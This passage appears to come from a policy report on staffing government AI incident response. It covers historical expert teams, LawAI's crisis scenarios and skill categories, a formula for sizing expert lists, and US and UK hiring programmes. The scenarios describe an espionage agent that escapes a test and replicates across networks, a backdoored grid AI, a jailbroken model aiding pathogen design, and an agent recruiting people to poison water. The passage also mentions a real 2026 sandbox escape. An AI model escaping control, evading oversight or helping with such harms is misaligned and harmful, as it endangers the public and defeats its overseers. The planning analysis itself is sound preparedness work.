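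EIS officers have mostly worked at the invitation of state governments. That role was contested at first because the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had investigated epidemics for decades. Langmuir wrote that when CDC officials asked whether NIH would answer every request from a state, the reply was "Certainly not. Only the interesting ones." The two agencies agreed that whichever received a request would clear it with the other before sending anyone. The CDC also accepted the requests that didn't interest NIH, and was soon answering nearly all requests from states.

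The EIS had more power over its people. Every officer was on call at all times, and the Surgeon General could order any of them to an emergency. Some state health officials disliked losing staff this way, but the CDC rarely relaxed the rule. State officials who called for help sometimes had an epidemiologist in their office the same day.

NEST advises whichever agency is in charge, normally the FBI for a threat inside the United States. Advisers can still change a decision if the people in charge have to listen to them. In September 1980 a missile exploded in its silo near Damascus, Arkansas, and threw its nuclear warhead into a ditch. A military bomb disposal team planned to drag the warhead out with a chain, and its commander wanted the "eggheads" to get out of the way. The scientists insisted on taking an X-ray first. The X-ray showed that the warhead was safe to move. The commander's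 plan might well have worked, but he had proposed it without knowing whether the warhead was safe to move.

HealthCare.gov had the opposite problem, because nobody seemed to be in charge. Mike Abbott, who helped rescue the site, told Time that he never worked out who had been responsible for the launch. The administration brought in Jeffrey Zients, a former budget official, to help manage what it called a "tech surge", according to Nextgov's *Zients to lead HealthCare.gov reboot* (2013). The engineers then worked alongside the staff and contractors who had built the site, and didn't need to take over its legal or policy work. Someone with the president's support could now settle arguments between contractors.

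### What happened afterwards

OSRD was abolished soon after the emergency ended, on 31 December 1947 according to the National Archives' *Guide to Federal Records*. The Atomic Energy Commission, NIH and the armed forces took over its main fields of research, and many of the people it had trained went on to manage Cold War science. Gross and Sampat think the United States has had no comparable agency since, and that it could have used one during Covid-19 to coordinate research on treatments, tests and protective measures as well as vaccines.

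The EIS and NEST lasted because they had regular work between emergencies. NEST now searches for radiation at about a dozen major public events each year. EIS officers investigate outbreaks, and had an early chance to show their value in 1955, when a new polio vaccine caused cases of polio. *Alexander Duncan Langmuir* (Schultz and Schaffner, 2015) reports that Langmuir's staff traced the cases to a single manufacturer, Cutter Laboratories, within days.

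CDC's *Epidemic Intelligence Service 2025 Annual Update* (2026) reports that the programme had 4,175 alumni by February 2026, including more than a third of current state epidemiologists. Langmuir had hoped for this, thinking that in a disaster, graduates across the country would already know one another and how to work together. In 1980 he was confident that the great majority of those who had left public service would return if called, but no disaster had tested this.

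The CDC's Epidemic Intelligence Service (EIS) has shrunk, even though it is 75 years old. *Epidemic Assistance by the Epidemic Intelligence Service* gives a typical intake of about 80 officers from more than 500 applicants for 2005 to 2014. The class of 2026 has 40 officers, chosen from 274. Early in 2025 the Trump administration warned EIS officers that it would fire them, then apparently relented, according to CBS News' *CDC's "disease detectives" apparently spared in DOGE cuts at health agencies*. That October the officers received dismissal notices and were then reinstated, according to Fortune (2025). One official blamed a system error. In October 2026, more than a year after cutting 30% of its workforce, the CDC as a whole was still slow to hire replacements, according to ABC News' *CDC lags in hiring behind other health agencies after DOGE cuts* (2026).

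The US Digital Service was founded in August 2014 and first led by Dickerson. In January 2025 President Trump renamed it the US DOGE Service and made it the base for his campaign to shrink the federal government. The office dismissed some of its original engineers, and 21 others resigned together in February. It still existed in law but had lost much of the expertise that justified creating it.

Britain also broke up its Vaccine Taskforce. The country gave its first Covid-19 vaccination outside a trial on 8 December 2020, less than eight months after the government announced the taskforce. That month, the National Audit Office estimated that buying, making and delivering vaccines could cost up to £11.7 billion. The taskforce's chair, Kate Bingham, left at the end of the year, and in 2022 the government divided its work between a health agency and an office for the life sciences. Bingham complained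 that the government was throwing away hard-won experience. The Frontier AI Taskforce, which started with £100 million, avoided this loss by becoming a permanent institute before its temporary staff left.

### Expertise unused or lost

The closure of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) is the best-known case of a government giving up its own technical advisers. Congress created OTA in 1972 to study new technologies. By the early 1990s it had roughly 200 staff and a budget of a little over $20 million a year, and over its lifetime it produced about 750 studies. In 1995 a new Republican majority, which had promised to cut Congress's own spending, stopped funding the office. Critics also said its studies took too long, often more than a year, to help legislators with votes. Congress never repealed the law behind OTA, so it could revive the office by funding it, but it has not done so in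 three decades.

OTA was closed despite its legal basis, experienced staff and respected record. It is hard to prove that the closure led to poor technology laws, as supporters often claim, because Congress had ignored plenty of OTA's advice while the office existed. The case does show that good work needs defenders with power over the budget. An office may find such defenders more easily if it answers urgent questions in days than if it delivers studies after lawmakers have voted.

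Several organisations raised concerns about HealthCare.gov before it crashed, but managers either did not pass the warnings on or did not act on them. The HHS Office of Inspector General (2017), the health department's internal watchdog, reached this conclusion after interviewing 86 officials, staff and contractors. It also found that managers had become resistant to bad news and never seriously considered delaying the launch. More engineers would have helped little at that stage if managers had failed to act on their warnings too.

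### How much the cases can prove

Most of these cases are famous because they succeeded. Nobody has compiled a full list of the times governments called in experts, so there is no way to calculate how often it helps. Much of the evidence also comes from people with a stake in the programmes they describe. Langmuir founded the programme he praised, and Tilden and Boyd wrote about their own department's team. Gross and Sampat warn that OSRD's leaders had policy aims of their own when they wrote its history.

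Accounts of the website rescue differ, as one would expect, on why it succeeded. The U.S. Digital Service's *Stabilizing and Improving HealthCare.gov* presents the recovery as proof of what small teams of the best private engineers can do for government. The inspector general gives more credit to changes in management, which had staff and contractors work as one team regardless of employer and drop less important features. Both explanations are probably right, but an agency that believes only the first might recruit brilliant outsiders without fixing the confusion that caused the failure.

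The successful mobilisations also had failures. OSRD tested more than 14,000 compounds in its search for a malaria drug and found an excellent one, chloroquine, but too late for the war. Atabrine, which predated the programme, protected soldiers instead. In August 1980 NEST joined other bomb experts at a casino near Lake Tahoe, where an extortionist had left a large conventional bomb. They studied it for more than 30 hours, then set it off while trying to disable it. The building was empty, but the explosion wrecked much of it. NEST's leaders improved their equipment afterwards because they realised they could not have disabled a nuclear bomb with similar traps.

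Exercises can hide such weaknesses. In October 1994 more than 800 people from several agencies took part in Mirage Gold, a mock hunt for nuclear bombs in New Orleans. The official report was positive, but the admiral in charge of NEST wrote that organisers had placed equipment in advance and leaked the location of a bomb. His complaint led to a full review and better coordination between agencies. A government that tests its AI response only in exercises designed to succeed will learn very little about how well that response works.

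The cases support some limited conclusions. Where experts were useful within days, they were already doing similar work for somebody, and an official with power was willing to listen to them. The history cannot support the inference, which advocates often make, that a new agency, a famous leader or a large budget would produce the same results for AI, particularly since OSRD's model has never been used in full again.

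### Where the comparison with AI fails

The biggest difference between these cases and an AI emergency is who employs the experts. NEST's scientists came from the government's own nuclear laboratories and had no commercial interest in what they found. The engineers who came to repair HealthCare.gov had not built it. An honest diagnosis of a frontier model by the people who built it could cost their employer a great deal of money, while experts from rival companies would have an incentive to overstate the problem. OSRD handled patent conflicts by bargaining, but its contractors were helping to defeat a foreign enemy, and their own products were not under suspicion.

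The government also owned HealthCare.gov and could order any repair, whereas experts may need a company's permission, or a legal order, even to examine its AI model. An AI failure would not always be as obvious as a website that millions of people cannot use.

Nationality is another obstacle. Many leading AI researchers in the United States are foreign citizens, and an American security clearance normally requires citizenship. During the Second World War, officials made exceptions for a few eminent refugees, including Enrico Fermi, who led the construction of the first nuclear reactor in 1942 and remained an Italian citizen until 1944. An agency dealing with a sudden AI incident may lack both the time and the political support to do the same, though it could give foreign experts unclassified work.

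AI knowledge also goes out of date faster than knowledge of epidemiology. An epidemiologist who left the EIS in the 1960s could still investigate an outbreak in 1980, which is why Langmuir could count nearly all his graduates as a reserve. Former employees of frontier AI companies would be useful as a reserve for a much shorter time. But methods such as preserving evidence and testing one explanation at a time should stay relevant longer, so former experts could still help a team that includes people with current knowledge.

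The Frontier AI Taskforce is a comparison with fewer of these problems, because it recruited AI researchers in peacetime, under an elected government, and competed with the same companies to hire them. It shows that a determined government can assemble a credible technical team in about six months. But the Taskforce was building a testing organisation and faced no emergency. Six months would be far too slow for any of the crises governments now have in mind.

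## Working out which skills are needed and how many people

A government that wants experts ready before a crisis has to decide which experts it needs and how many. The White House memorandum that ordered an American reserve in June 2026 specifies neither, so the officials who set up the reserve have to work out both.

Planners first choose a set of plausible crises and list what technical experts would have to do in each one. They then match those tasks to skills, count the people in government who already have those skills, and calculate how many more they need. An agency that starts by counting its own staff will probably plan for the crises those people can already handle.

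*Building AI Surge Capacity*, which LawAI wrote with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and other researchers, works through the first three steps in detail. It covers only the United States, but another government could apply the same method to different crises.

### Choosing scenarios

LawAI first asked AI security practitioners which crises would require both the federal government and specialised knowledge of AI. It kept the crises that met three conditions. The crisis had to be plausible within two to five years. It had to fall clearly under federal jurisdiction or affect national security. AI experts coordinated by the government also had to be able to reduce the harm substantially, beyond what existing emergency teams could do. Outside experts then reviewed the details over several rounds.

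This produced seven scenarios. Two are about defence: a company's model works out secrets about American spy satellites from public information, and a military warning system raises false alerts. Two are about cyber security. In one, a hostile state has hidden a backdoor in the AI that defends the power grid. In the other, American intelligence builds an AI agent for espionage and gives it access to its own weights, so that nobody can trace its work abroad to the United States. The agent escapes during a test, copies itself across networks, and starts looking for computing power in Europe, Russia and China.

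The last three involve biological or chemical weapons. In one, hackers steal and publish the weights of a model that is good at biological design. In another, someone jailbreaks a company's model (gets round its safeguards) and uses it to make an existing pathogen deadlier and more contagious. In the third, a drug company's AI agent designs a toxic compound, then tries to recruit people online to drop it into a reservoir.

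LawAI gives no probabilities for these scenarios and accepts that readers will disagree about which are likely. It also warns that a real emergency may not resemble any of them. Kimi K3's escape from its sandbox in 2026 was a much milder version of the espionage scenario, but one case is little evidence of how often the full version might happen.

The scenarios also can't show that AI crises in general need AI experts, because each one had to be a crisis in which such experts would make a large difference. Some AI crises might mostly need doctors, electricians or diplomats. The scenarios are more useful for comparing skills, and planners who don't know how likely each crisis is can start with the skills that several different crises would require.

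### From tasks to skills

According to LawAI, experts in a crisis have to find the cause of the problem, judge what the system could do next, contain it and repair it. These tasks become more specific in each scenario. In the one with the escaped espionage agent, experts look for patterns of behaviour that identify it, so that the authorities can cut off its computing power and money even when it imitates legitimate activity. They tell companies about its tactics and help them protect vulnerable data centres. They also investigate why it failed to distinguish the test from the networks outside.

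Planners should write a deadline beside each task, because an expert whose task can wait a week doesn't need to be on call at night. Somebody has to start tracking the agent's copies at once, while the investigation of the original test could begin a few days later. In the satellite case, LawAI thinks an overnight response may be unnecessary, although secrets stay exposed for as long as the problem lasts.

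The definition of an AI incident also affects the list of tasks. The White House memorandum defines AI incident response as preparing for, detecting, analysing and recovering from degraded performance, data loss or data leaks in an AI system. This covers a faulty warning system but doesn't obviously cover a model that works perfectly while helping someone make a pathogen. An agency that took its tasks from this definition could therefore leave out misuse.

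The government needs to count the people required for incident response separately from those required for other AI work. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) treats incident response as one of three capacities the government needs for AI, alongside awareness of what is happening and the ability to change policy quickly. LawAI considers only incident response. The people who watch for early signs of danger may have similar skills to those who respond, but they can't keep watch while they are dealing with an emergency.

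LawAI sorts the technical skills into eight categories:

- **Foundational research and safety engineering** covers methods for understanding and controlling models, such as examining their internal workings or making them forget dangerous knowledge.
- **Model evaluation and red-teaming** includes testing what a model can do and tracing a harmful output to the model's weights, its later training or a user's prompt.
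- **Multi-agent interactions and safety** deals with problems that arise when several AI systems work together, such as collusion or errors that feed on one another.
- **Engineering and hardware** covers monitoring a running model, restoring an earlier version and shutting it down safely.
- **Adversarial defence** means protecting models under attack and removing backdoors.
- **Application-layer security** protects the products built on a model from jailbreaks and from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads.
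- **Data integrity and forensics** includes finding contaminated or sensitive training data and tracing where it came from.
- **Systems safety and risk governance** means checking a model's security against official standards and writing safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe.

The table uses shortened names for these categories.

| Scenario | Main technical tasks | Skills that LawAI lists |
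|---|---|---|
| Model works out satellite secrets | Find out what leaked; check other models | Foundational research, evaluation, engineering, data forensics |
| Warning system raises false alerts | Find the cause; restore human checks | Foundational research, evaluation, multi-agent safety, engineering, adversarial defence, data forensics |
| Backdoor in the power grid's AI | Find the trigger; design a safe override | Foundational research, evaluation, multi-agent safety, engineering, adversarial defence, data forensics |
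| Espionage agent escapes | Track its copies; cut off its resources | Foundational research, evaluation, multi-agent safety, engineering |
| Hackers publish stolen weights | Judge the danger; protect other models | Evaluation, adversarial defence |
| Jailbroken model helps make a pathogen | Trace the models and tools; improve safeguards | Foundational research, evaluation, adversarial defence, data forensics, risk governance |
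| Drug-design agent makes a poison | Shut it down; look for related threats | Foundational research, evaluation, multi-agent safety |

Evaluation appears in all seven scenarios and foundational research in six. Multi-agent safety, engineering, adversarial defence and data forensics appear in four each, and risk governance in one. An agency that can afford only a few experts should therefore probably begin with evaluators, who are also useful between emergencies.

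Application-layer security doesn't appear in the table, which is odd because the pathogen scenario starts with a jailbreak and the experts' tasks include making models more resistant to the same technique. There is a similar problem with stolen weights. LawAI first places the protection of weights under adversarial defence, but an appendix adds a ninth category, security engineering, that covers storing them safely, and no scenario lists that category. These look like oversights, so an agency should treat the table as a first draft and do its own matching of tasks to skills.

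### People who know two fields

The hardest people to find are those who know both AI and biology, or both AI and cybersecurity. Officials and other experts told LawAI that people with world-class knowledge of AI and a second field were exceedingly rare. One reason is that each field takes years to learn, and someone who excels at one can get a good job without learning the other.

The pathogen scenario shows why a crisis may need expertise in both biology and AI. Investigators have to work out whether AI contributed to the attack, which models and biological design tools the attacker used, and how the attacker got round safeguards. Those safeguards include the screening software that DNA suppliers use to block dangerous orders, and researchers have shown that AI-designed proteins can get past it. A biologist may recognise that the pathogen is unusual without knowing what a model could have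 contributed. An AI specialist can examine the model's records but may not know which of its answers would have helped in a laboratory.

A team could pair the two specialists, but they would need to understand each other. According to LawAI, developing a shared technical language usually takes far longer than a crisis lasts. Pairs who had already worked together could still be a good substitute for one person with both skills, and a government can arrange such pairings much sooner than it can train a biologist in machine learning.

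The US government has plenty of cybersecurity experts but few who also know AI well. One of LawAI's interviewees saw an acute lack of people with both the technical knowledge and the project management skills to run projects that combine the two. The interviewee also said the government keeps losing biology talent, though some experts remain at NIST and the national laboratories.

### Counting who is already in government

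The US government has struggled to count its own AI experts, though this should be easier than counting experts outside government because officials can ask their own agencies. *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an audit of the Defense Department by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the department could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which posts needed AI skills. The department had described the main AI roles and identified some relevant occupations, such as computer scientist, but it had not made anyone responsible for marking those roles in its personnel databases or set a deadline for doing so.

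Progress since then has been slow. In August 2024 the department told GAO that it would mark the roles by September 2026 and finish other steps by March 2027, though it needed more money. By September 2025 it had sent no update, and all three of GAO's recommendations were still open, though one had been partly carried out. The September 2026 deadline has now passed.

Gehlhaus, Hodge and colleagues (2021), in *The DOD's Hidden Artificial Intelligence Workforce*, found that the US Department of Defense had AI experts among both its civilian staff and the armed forces, but that inconsistent ways of organising jobs made them hard to identify and use. Definitions add to the difficulty. Gehlhaus, Hodge and Rotner (2023), in the follow-up *DOD's Emerging Digital Workforce*, also covered people who work on data, analytics and software. This broader definition was closer to how the department plans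 its workforce, but it would greatly overstate how many people could serve on a crisis team, since most software developers have never investigated a faulty AI model.

Civilian agencies have similar problems. A second GAO report published that week, also called *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), found gaps or errors in 15 of 20 agencies' lists of how they used AI. Two lists included systems that turned out not to be AI. By May 2024 the federal Office of Personnel Management (OPM) had estimated how many AI-related jobs the government had and forecast future numbers, but it had not created or updated an official job category for them. Doing so would make the people in those jobs easier to find.

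Even good records would miss some experts. *Government AI Hire, Use, Buy (HUB) Roundtable Series* (Hague, Oxenstierna and Oschinski, 2025) describes a discussion in which one participant estimated that 20% of the government's AI talent goes unidentified. If that is right, an inventory that found 80 experts would have missed another 20. This was one person's guess, but others said that agencies often hire AI specialists without a clear project and then move them to general IT work, which could plausibly explain it. Some participants wanted a shared list of AI roles and skills, like the one NIST maintains for cybersecurity.

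LawAI learned from its interviews that the government has no comprehensive database of AI security experts with clearances, and that agencies often don't know what technical skills other agencies have. It recommends that each agency record its experts' skills, training, clearances and knowledge of a second field, and report this to OPM. A team can begin with public sources. Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* lists relevant offices, including some that planners might overlook, such as a Treasury office that coordinates the response to financial-sector incidents.

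OPM may struggle with this information. GAO (2026) reported that OPM lost 35% of its staff between December 2024 and March 2026, and that 57% of those who left had at least 11 years' service. OPM also runs an online dashboard of the government's cyber workforce, but GAO found that OPM didn't know how much the 20 or more participating agencies used it. An AI inventory could go unused unless the officials who assemble crisis teams help to design it.

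Inventories also go out of date quickly. The Department of Homeland Security hired about 50 people for an AI Corps in 2024, and a number of them had left when LawAI wrote about it in November 2025. The Pentagon eliminated roughly 78,000 civilian positions in 2025, about a tenth of the total, without assessing the effects, according to Air Force Times' *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds*. Nobody can say how many of those positions AI experts held, because the department had not finished identifying its experts before it made the cuts.

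An inventory should also record what people can do now, and certificates are weak evidence of that. ARI describes a draft of the 2027 defence bill that would require people in critical purchasing jobs to demonstrate their proficiency, including in AI. Completing training would not be enough. A crisis team has even more reason to require demonstrated skill. The simplest check is to give people an old incident and see whether they can diagnose it.

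### Sizing the gap

Once planners know which skills are missing, they can estimate how many outside experts to put on a list. The list has to be longer than the team, because some people won't answer, some employers won't let them go, and some won't have a clearance in time. A simple formula allows for this:

Names needed = (seats × shifts) ÷ (share reachable × share released by employers × share cleared)

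A seat is a position that somebody must fill throughout the working period. Suppose a crisis like the false military alerts needs five experts from each of six skill categories at a time, or 30 seats. With two shifts a day, the government needs 60 people. If it can reach 70% of the people on its list, employers release 60% of those it reaches, and 80% of those released have clearances, about a third of the list will arrive (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.336). The list therefore needs at least 179 names (60 ÷ 0.336, rounded up).

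These numbers are illustrative, and no agency has published real ones for AI. The example still helps show which assumptions matter most. Each row in the table below changes only one assumption.

| Change to the example | Names needed |
|---|---|
| No change | 179 |
| Everyone has a clearance beforehand | 143 |
| Only 20% have clearances | 715 |
| Employers release 30% | 358 |
| Three shifts a day | 268 |
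| Government staff fill eight of the seats on both shifts | 131 |

The clearance figure makes the largest difference, and 80% is realistic only if the government has vetted most people in advance. Employers' cooperation matters nearly as much, and a planner can learn more about it by asking companies for written commitments than by refining the estimate.

The formula gives an average, so a list of 179 would yield fewer than 60 people almost half the time. If people's availability is independent, the government would need about 210 names for a 95% chance of filling all 60 places. But availability won't be fully independent. A crisis at a large AI company could keep dozens of its employees at work on the same day, so the list should include people from many employers.

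Rare skills need a separate calculation. Suppose one of the 30 seats requires someone who knows both AI and biology, which means two people over two shifts. The formula gives six names, but with six there is about a one in three chance that fewer than two will come. To have a 95% chance of getting at least two, planners need 13 names. Thirteen such people may be very hard to find, and a list of 179 people can look complete while including only three or four of them. Planners should therefore report the gap for each skill as well as the total.

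### How far AI agents reduce the numbers

AI agents may make some of these people unnecessary, because agents can search logs, run thousands of tests on a model and draft rules for detecting an attack. By December 2026 two models could break into AISI's hardest simulated company network, so agents can do some of the work of a skilled security expert. If 20 of the 30 seats involved this kind of work and agents halved the number of people needed for it, the team would shrink to 20 seats and the list from 179 names to 120.

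The halving is only an assumption, and there is little public evidence from real incidents to test it. GAO (2026) is already developing AI tools to extend what its analysts can do, such as finding patterns in data, but auditors have time to check the results, while a crisis team may have to act on them within hours. An agency could get a better estimate by running the same exercise with two teams, one with agents and one without, and comparing how long they take and how many mistakes they make.

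Agents might help most with the shortage of people who know two fields. A model with broad knowledge of both could explain a biologist's concern to an AI engineer, and the engineer's findings to the biologist. But companies train their models to refuse dangerous questions about biology, so the government would need to arrange suitable access in advance. The specialists would still have to notice when the model was wrong.

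An agent can also be unreliable for investigating AI if it runs on the model under suspicion or a closely related one, because it may have the same flaw or backdoor. For example, a second copy of the faulty warning system might accept evidence that the first one forged. A team should therefore use models from more than one developer and have people check the most important findings against the original data. Those checks take time, which limits how many positions the agency can cut.

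An agency that depends on a company's model during a crisis also risks the company withdrawing or changing it. The White House memorandum directs national security agencies to prevent this through contracts or other means. An agency that has cut its list of experts because of AI agents should also have a plan in case those agents stop working.

Some decisions need a person who answers to the government, however good AI agents become. Officials may have to decide whether to disconnect, during an attack, the AI that protects a power grid, whether a warning justifies putting forces on alert, or whether to order a company to shut down a model that millions of people use. In making these decisions, officials must weigh one group's safety against another's, and the public needs to be able to hold someone responsible. The memorandum also keeps commanders and agency heads accountable for ensuring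 that AI use respects civil liberties and privacy law.

Most outside experts would not make such decisions. LawAI expects them mainly to solve specific technical problems, which is the work agents are most likely to take over. Agents may therefore reduce the need for outside experts more than the need for permanent technical staff. An official deciding whether to disconnect the grid's AI needs someone nearby who can tell whether an agent's diagnosis is sound and will speak up if it is not.

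## Hiring experts into government posts

A government that wants its own experts in place before a crisis can offer permanent jobs or fixed terms, and can recruit senior people or recent graduates. It can place them in one institute or across agencies, and pay them ordinary or special salaries. The United States has tried most of these options since 2023. Its hiring drives attracted many applicants, but recruits often took months to start work. Most of the advertised work involved using AI or replacing old computer systems, and little of it would prepare someone to investigate a dangerous model.

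### The AI Talent Surge

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 launched a National AI Talent Surge. In the following month, the government's technology recruitment programmes received on average nearly four times as many AI applications as in earlier periods, according to the AI and Tech Talent Task Force's *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024).

By the end of March 2024, five months after the order, the government had hired at least 172 people through the surge. Agencies recruited more than 150 of them directly, and most of the others came through the Presidential Innovation Fellows, a programme for senior technologists. The task force planned at least 72 more hires by the end of August, for a total of at least 244. LawAI's *US Tech Force* puts the total for the first year at around 250, so the surge roughly met its early plans. But agencies said they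 needed over 350 people beyond the 500 or more they intended to hire by September 2025.

These totals overstate how many technical experts arrived, because the task force counted "AI and AI-enabling" roles together. The AI-enabling roles included lawyers, product managers and recruiters. The task force reported that two fellowship programmes expected to hire 114 technologists in 2024, including 35 AI specialists. If the same share applied to all 250 hires, the surge brought in about 77 specialists, though agencies hiring directly may have chosen a different mix.

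OPM, the federal personnel office, tried to speed up hiring by giving agencies direct-hire authority for several technical occupations, which let them skip the usual rating and ranking of candidates. About 30% of the AI job announcements used it. Joint recruitment events also worked well. One event in autumn 2023 let 32 agencies advertise about 100 roles to 4,500 potential applicants and led to over a hundred hires.

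The Department of Homeland Security used direct-hire authority to recruit the 50 or so members of its AI Corps. The department wanted them to make air travel easier and safer, strengthen border security, combat child sexual abuse and defend against cyber threats. Only the cyber defence work is close to what an AI crisis team would do. But the corps was a good way for a department to hire quickly, because applicants had one recognisable programme to join and the department had one group of technologists to assign.

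| Programme | Main recruits | Terms | Where they work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential Innovation Fellows | Senior technologists | One year | Placed in agencies as advisers | 21 surge hires by March 2024 |
| US Digital Corps | Early-career technologists | Two years, leading to a permanent job | Lent to agencies by a central employer | 70 fellows in the 2024 class |
| Homeland Security AI Corps | AI technologists | Direct-hire posts | One department | About 50 hires in 2024 |
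| US Tech Force | Early-career technologists, with managers from companies | One or two years | Employed by individual agencies | About 500 at work by November 2026 |

### How US Tech Force works

OPM launched US Tech Force on 15 December 2025, under President Trump, to place about 1,000 technologists a year. OPM wanted people skilled in software engineering, AI, cybersecurity, data analysis or technical project management. It advertises the posts, tests the applicants and puts those who qualify on a shared list. Agencies then hire people from the list and pay their salaries. Mahmood reports that OPM planned teams of 30 to 40 people at most large agencies. The teams report directly to the head of the agency or a chosen deputy.

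OPM named 29 company partners at the launch, including OpenAI, Google's public sector business, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI, but not Anthropic. Partners can provide training and mentors, nominate their own employees, and promise to consider former participants for jobs. Nominated employees must resign or take unpaid leave while they work for the government. OPM expected to find most of the programme's managers through these nominations, so that experienced engineers from industry would lead teams of younger recruits.

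The Pentagon has its own track, War Force, which it announced with OPM in the summer of 2026. According to Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ campaign in push for software engineers*, the campaign sought hundreds of "forward-deployed engineers", the industry's term for engineers who work alongside the people using their software. The posts last up to two years and start at $125,776 a year. Recruits support the department's AI Acceleration Strategy and its department-wide computer projects. Tucker (2026), in *Pentagon recruiting new tech talent for AI implementation*, quotes an official promise of access to "policymaking and national-scale impact". That promise may attract ambitious engineers, but it is not evidence that many of them will test models for dangerous abilities.

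### OPM's case for the programme

Scott Kupor, OPM's director, wanted Tech Force to address shortages of both technology skills and young staff. Only about 7% of federal employees are under 30. In Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative*, he contrasted Tech Force with the US Digital Service, whose staff joined agencies for one project at a time. Tech Force recruits would be full-time agency employees and work on whatever the agency's leaders thought most important.

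Kupor also argued that central recruitment would be more efficient for both applicants and agencies. An engineer can apply once and be considered by many agencies, and a small agency that doesn't know how to test a programmer can rely on OPM's assessment. Mahmood reports more than 35,000 expressions of interest in the first month, or 35 for every place, though some may not have led to applications.

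OPM does not see departures after two years as a failure. Kupor hopes people will move between government and industry several times in their careers, and that both will benefit. This makes sense for AI, since an engineer who goes back to industry and later returns to government will know more about current models than one who never left.

### LawAI's criticisms and the results so far

In early 2026, LawAI said Tech Force had huge potential but predicted several problems. Agencies could appoint recruits quickly under a special hiring authority, but these recruits would still need security clearances, which take two to six months or more for an average new employee. LawAI recommended interim clearances, which let people start work before a final decision. It thought agencies used them unevenly, perhaps because they overestimated the risk that someone would later be refused a final clearance.

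Funding was another concern because Congress had not set aside money for the programme. At Tech Force's advertised salaries of about $130,000 to $195,000, 1,000 recruits would cost agencies between $130 million and $195 million a year, before benefits and equipment. An agency that hadn't budgeted for this might have to delay hiring. Mahmood suggests that Congress give OPM $50 million to pay a third of each salary, which would cover 1,000 recruits if the average salary were $150,000.

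LawAI also warned that selecting people centrally does not guarantee that agencies will hire them. OPM chose the finalists for the Presidential Management Fellows, an early-career programme that ended in 2025. Over the programme's last ten years, an average of half the finalists never got a federal job. Agencies had to pay OPM $8,000 for each finalist they hired, and many finalists may have taken other jobs while they waited. To stop agencies competing for the same engineers, LawAI suggested a matching system like the one that assigns American medical graduates to hospitals.

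The results support much of this. OPM originally wanted 1,000 Tech Force hires by the end of March 2026. According to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026), OPM began offering candidates to agencies only around April. In May it had hired roughly 200 people, but just 10 had started work. About 60 had started by June and about 500 by 17 November.

According to the May figures, 95% of the people hired were still waiting to start, so most of the delay at that point came after selection. Dawn Zimmer, the Energy Department's chief information officer, said in June that onboarding new employees took a long time even when Tech Force supplied the candidates. Pete Waterman, who runs the government's security approval programme for cloud services, blamed veterans' preference, the rules that give former members of the armed forces an advantage in federal hiring. His agency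 temporarily put him on leave after he wrote this on LinkedIn. OPM says it is hiring on a rolling basis and will reach its goal.

Tech Force's 500 recruits are half the number OPM promised, and they arrived months late. They are still about twice as many as the AI Talent Surge recruited in its first year, and a large majority seem to be engineers. But Tech Force began after the government had lost far more technical staff than it could replace. Terrill reports that the Pentagon alone lost more than 24,000 employees in technical occupations, a broad category, by the end of the 2025 financial year.

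Some of the delay could be specific to the first year, when OPM had to build the tests and the shared list. The number of people at work grew by about 440 between June and mid-November, or roughly 80 a month. At that rate, OPM would reach 1,000 around May 2027. Kupor now plans more recruitment tracks for individual departments, which may help if departments design the jobs themselves and prepare to receive people before OPM selects them.

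### How many recruits work on AI risk

The total of 500 doesn't distinguish engineers who study the dangers of AI from those who update a benefits website. Tech Force advertises projects in AI implementation, application development, data modernisation and digital services. LawAI pointed out that the list omits testing and monitoring AI models. It said this work would fit the programme's aims and might attract better applicants, since few jobs outside government offer comparable national security work.

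Most recruits are therefore probably working on modernisation, which is worth employing people for because old systems are expensive and often insecure. An engineer who knows how an agency's computers work could also help greatly if an AI system damaged them. Someone who has installed an AI agent in a tax office will know what data it can reach and how to disconnect it. A crisis team would still need other people to find out why the model behaved as it did.

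Assigning one in twenty of the 500 Tech Force engineers to evaluate frontier models would put 25 people on this work, more than CAISI's entire staff in late 2025. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, takes part in Tech Force, so OPM and the department could try this without a new programme. But early-career engineers need experienced evaluators to teach them, and a centre that small could not take on 25 beginners at once without giving up much of its own work.

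A government judging a programme to hire technical experts should ask agencies to report what each recruit does, using a few categories such as evaluation, security, incident response and general software. These reports would show how many of the total recruits could contribute to a crisis team, and whether agencies that asked for evaluators had received them.

### One institute or many agencies

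Britain has concentrated its evaluators in AISI, a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Specialists can more easily check one another's work there, and senior researchers can judge applicants whom an ordinary personnel office might misjudge. An institute can also buy shared computing power. The disadvantage is that the evaluators work apart from the ministries and public services where an AI failure might happen.

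AISI has recruited some senior staff from the companies whose models it tests. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, came from Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung had worked at OpenAI. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced in September that Leung, who was already the institute's link to ministers, would also be security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. Relying on one person for this link is quick and inexpensive, but the link could disappear if that person left.

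AISI's job adverts in 2024 and 2025 offered technical staff between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, including a special allowance on top of ordinary civil service pay. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI research, advertised a permanent senior post in October 2026 (*Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling*) at £96,000 to £115,000. AISI can therefore pay its most senior researchers well by British public-sector standards, though leading AI companies in London pay much more.

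Four of the eight vacancies on the AI Security Institute's recruitment page are permanently open invitations to express interest, including one for a research director and one for its cyber team. The others include a post for a senior software engineer working on chemical and biological risks. An open invitation lets an institute list candidates before it has money for a post and contact them quickly when it does.

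CAISI also concentrates its specialists, but on a much smaller scale. In December 2025, NIST advertised a job at CAISI evaluating AI models in Washington or San Francisco, with a salary of $120,579 to $195,200. The San Francisco office helps CAISI recruit people who don't want to leave the centre of the AI industry. But staff must work in person, and NIST employs only US citizens, which excludes many researchers who live nearby. CAISI can also bring in guest researchers and work with non-profit organisations, according to ExecutiveGov. It had seventeen tasks under the president's AI Action Plan at the time, almost one for each member of staff.

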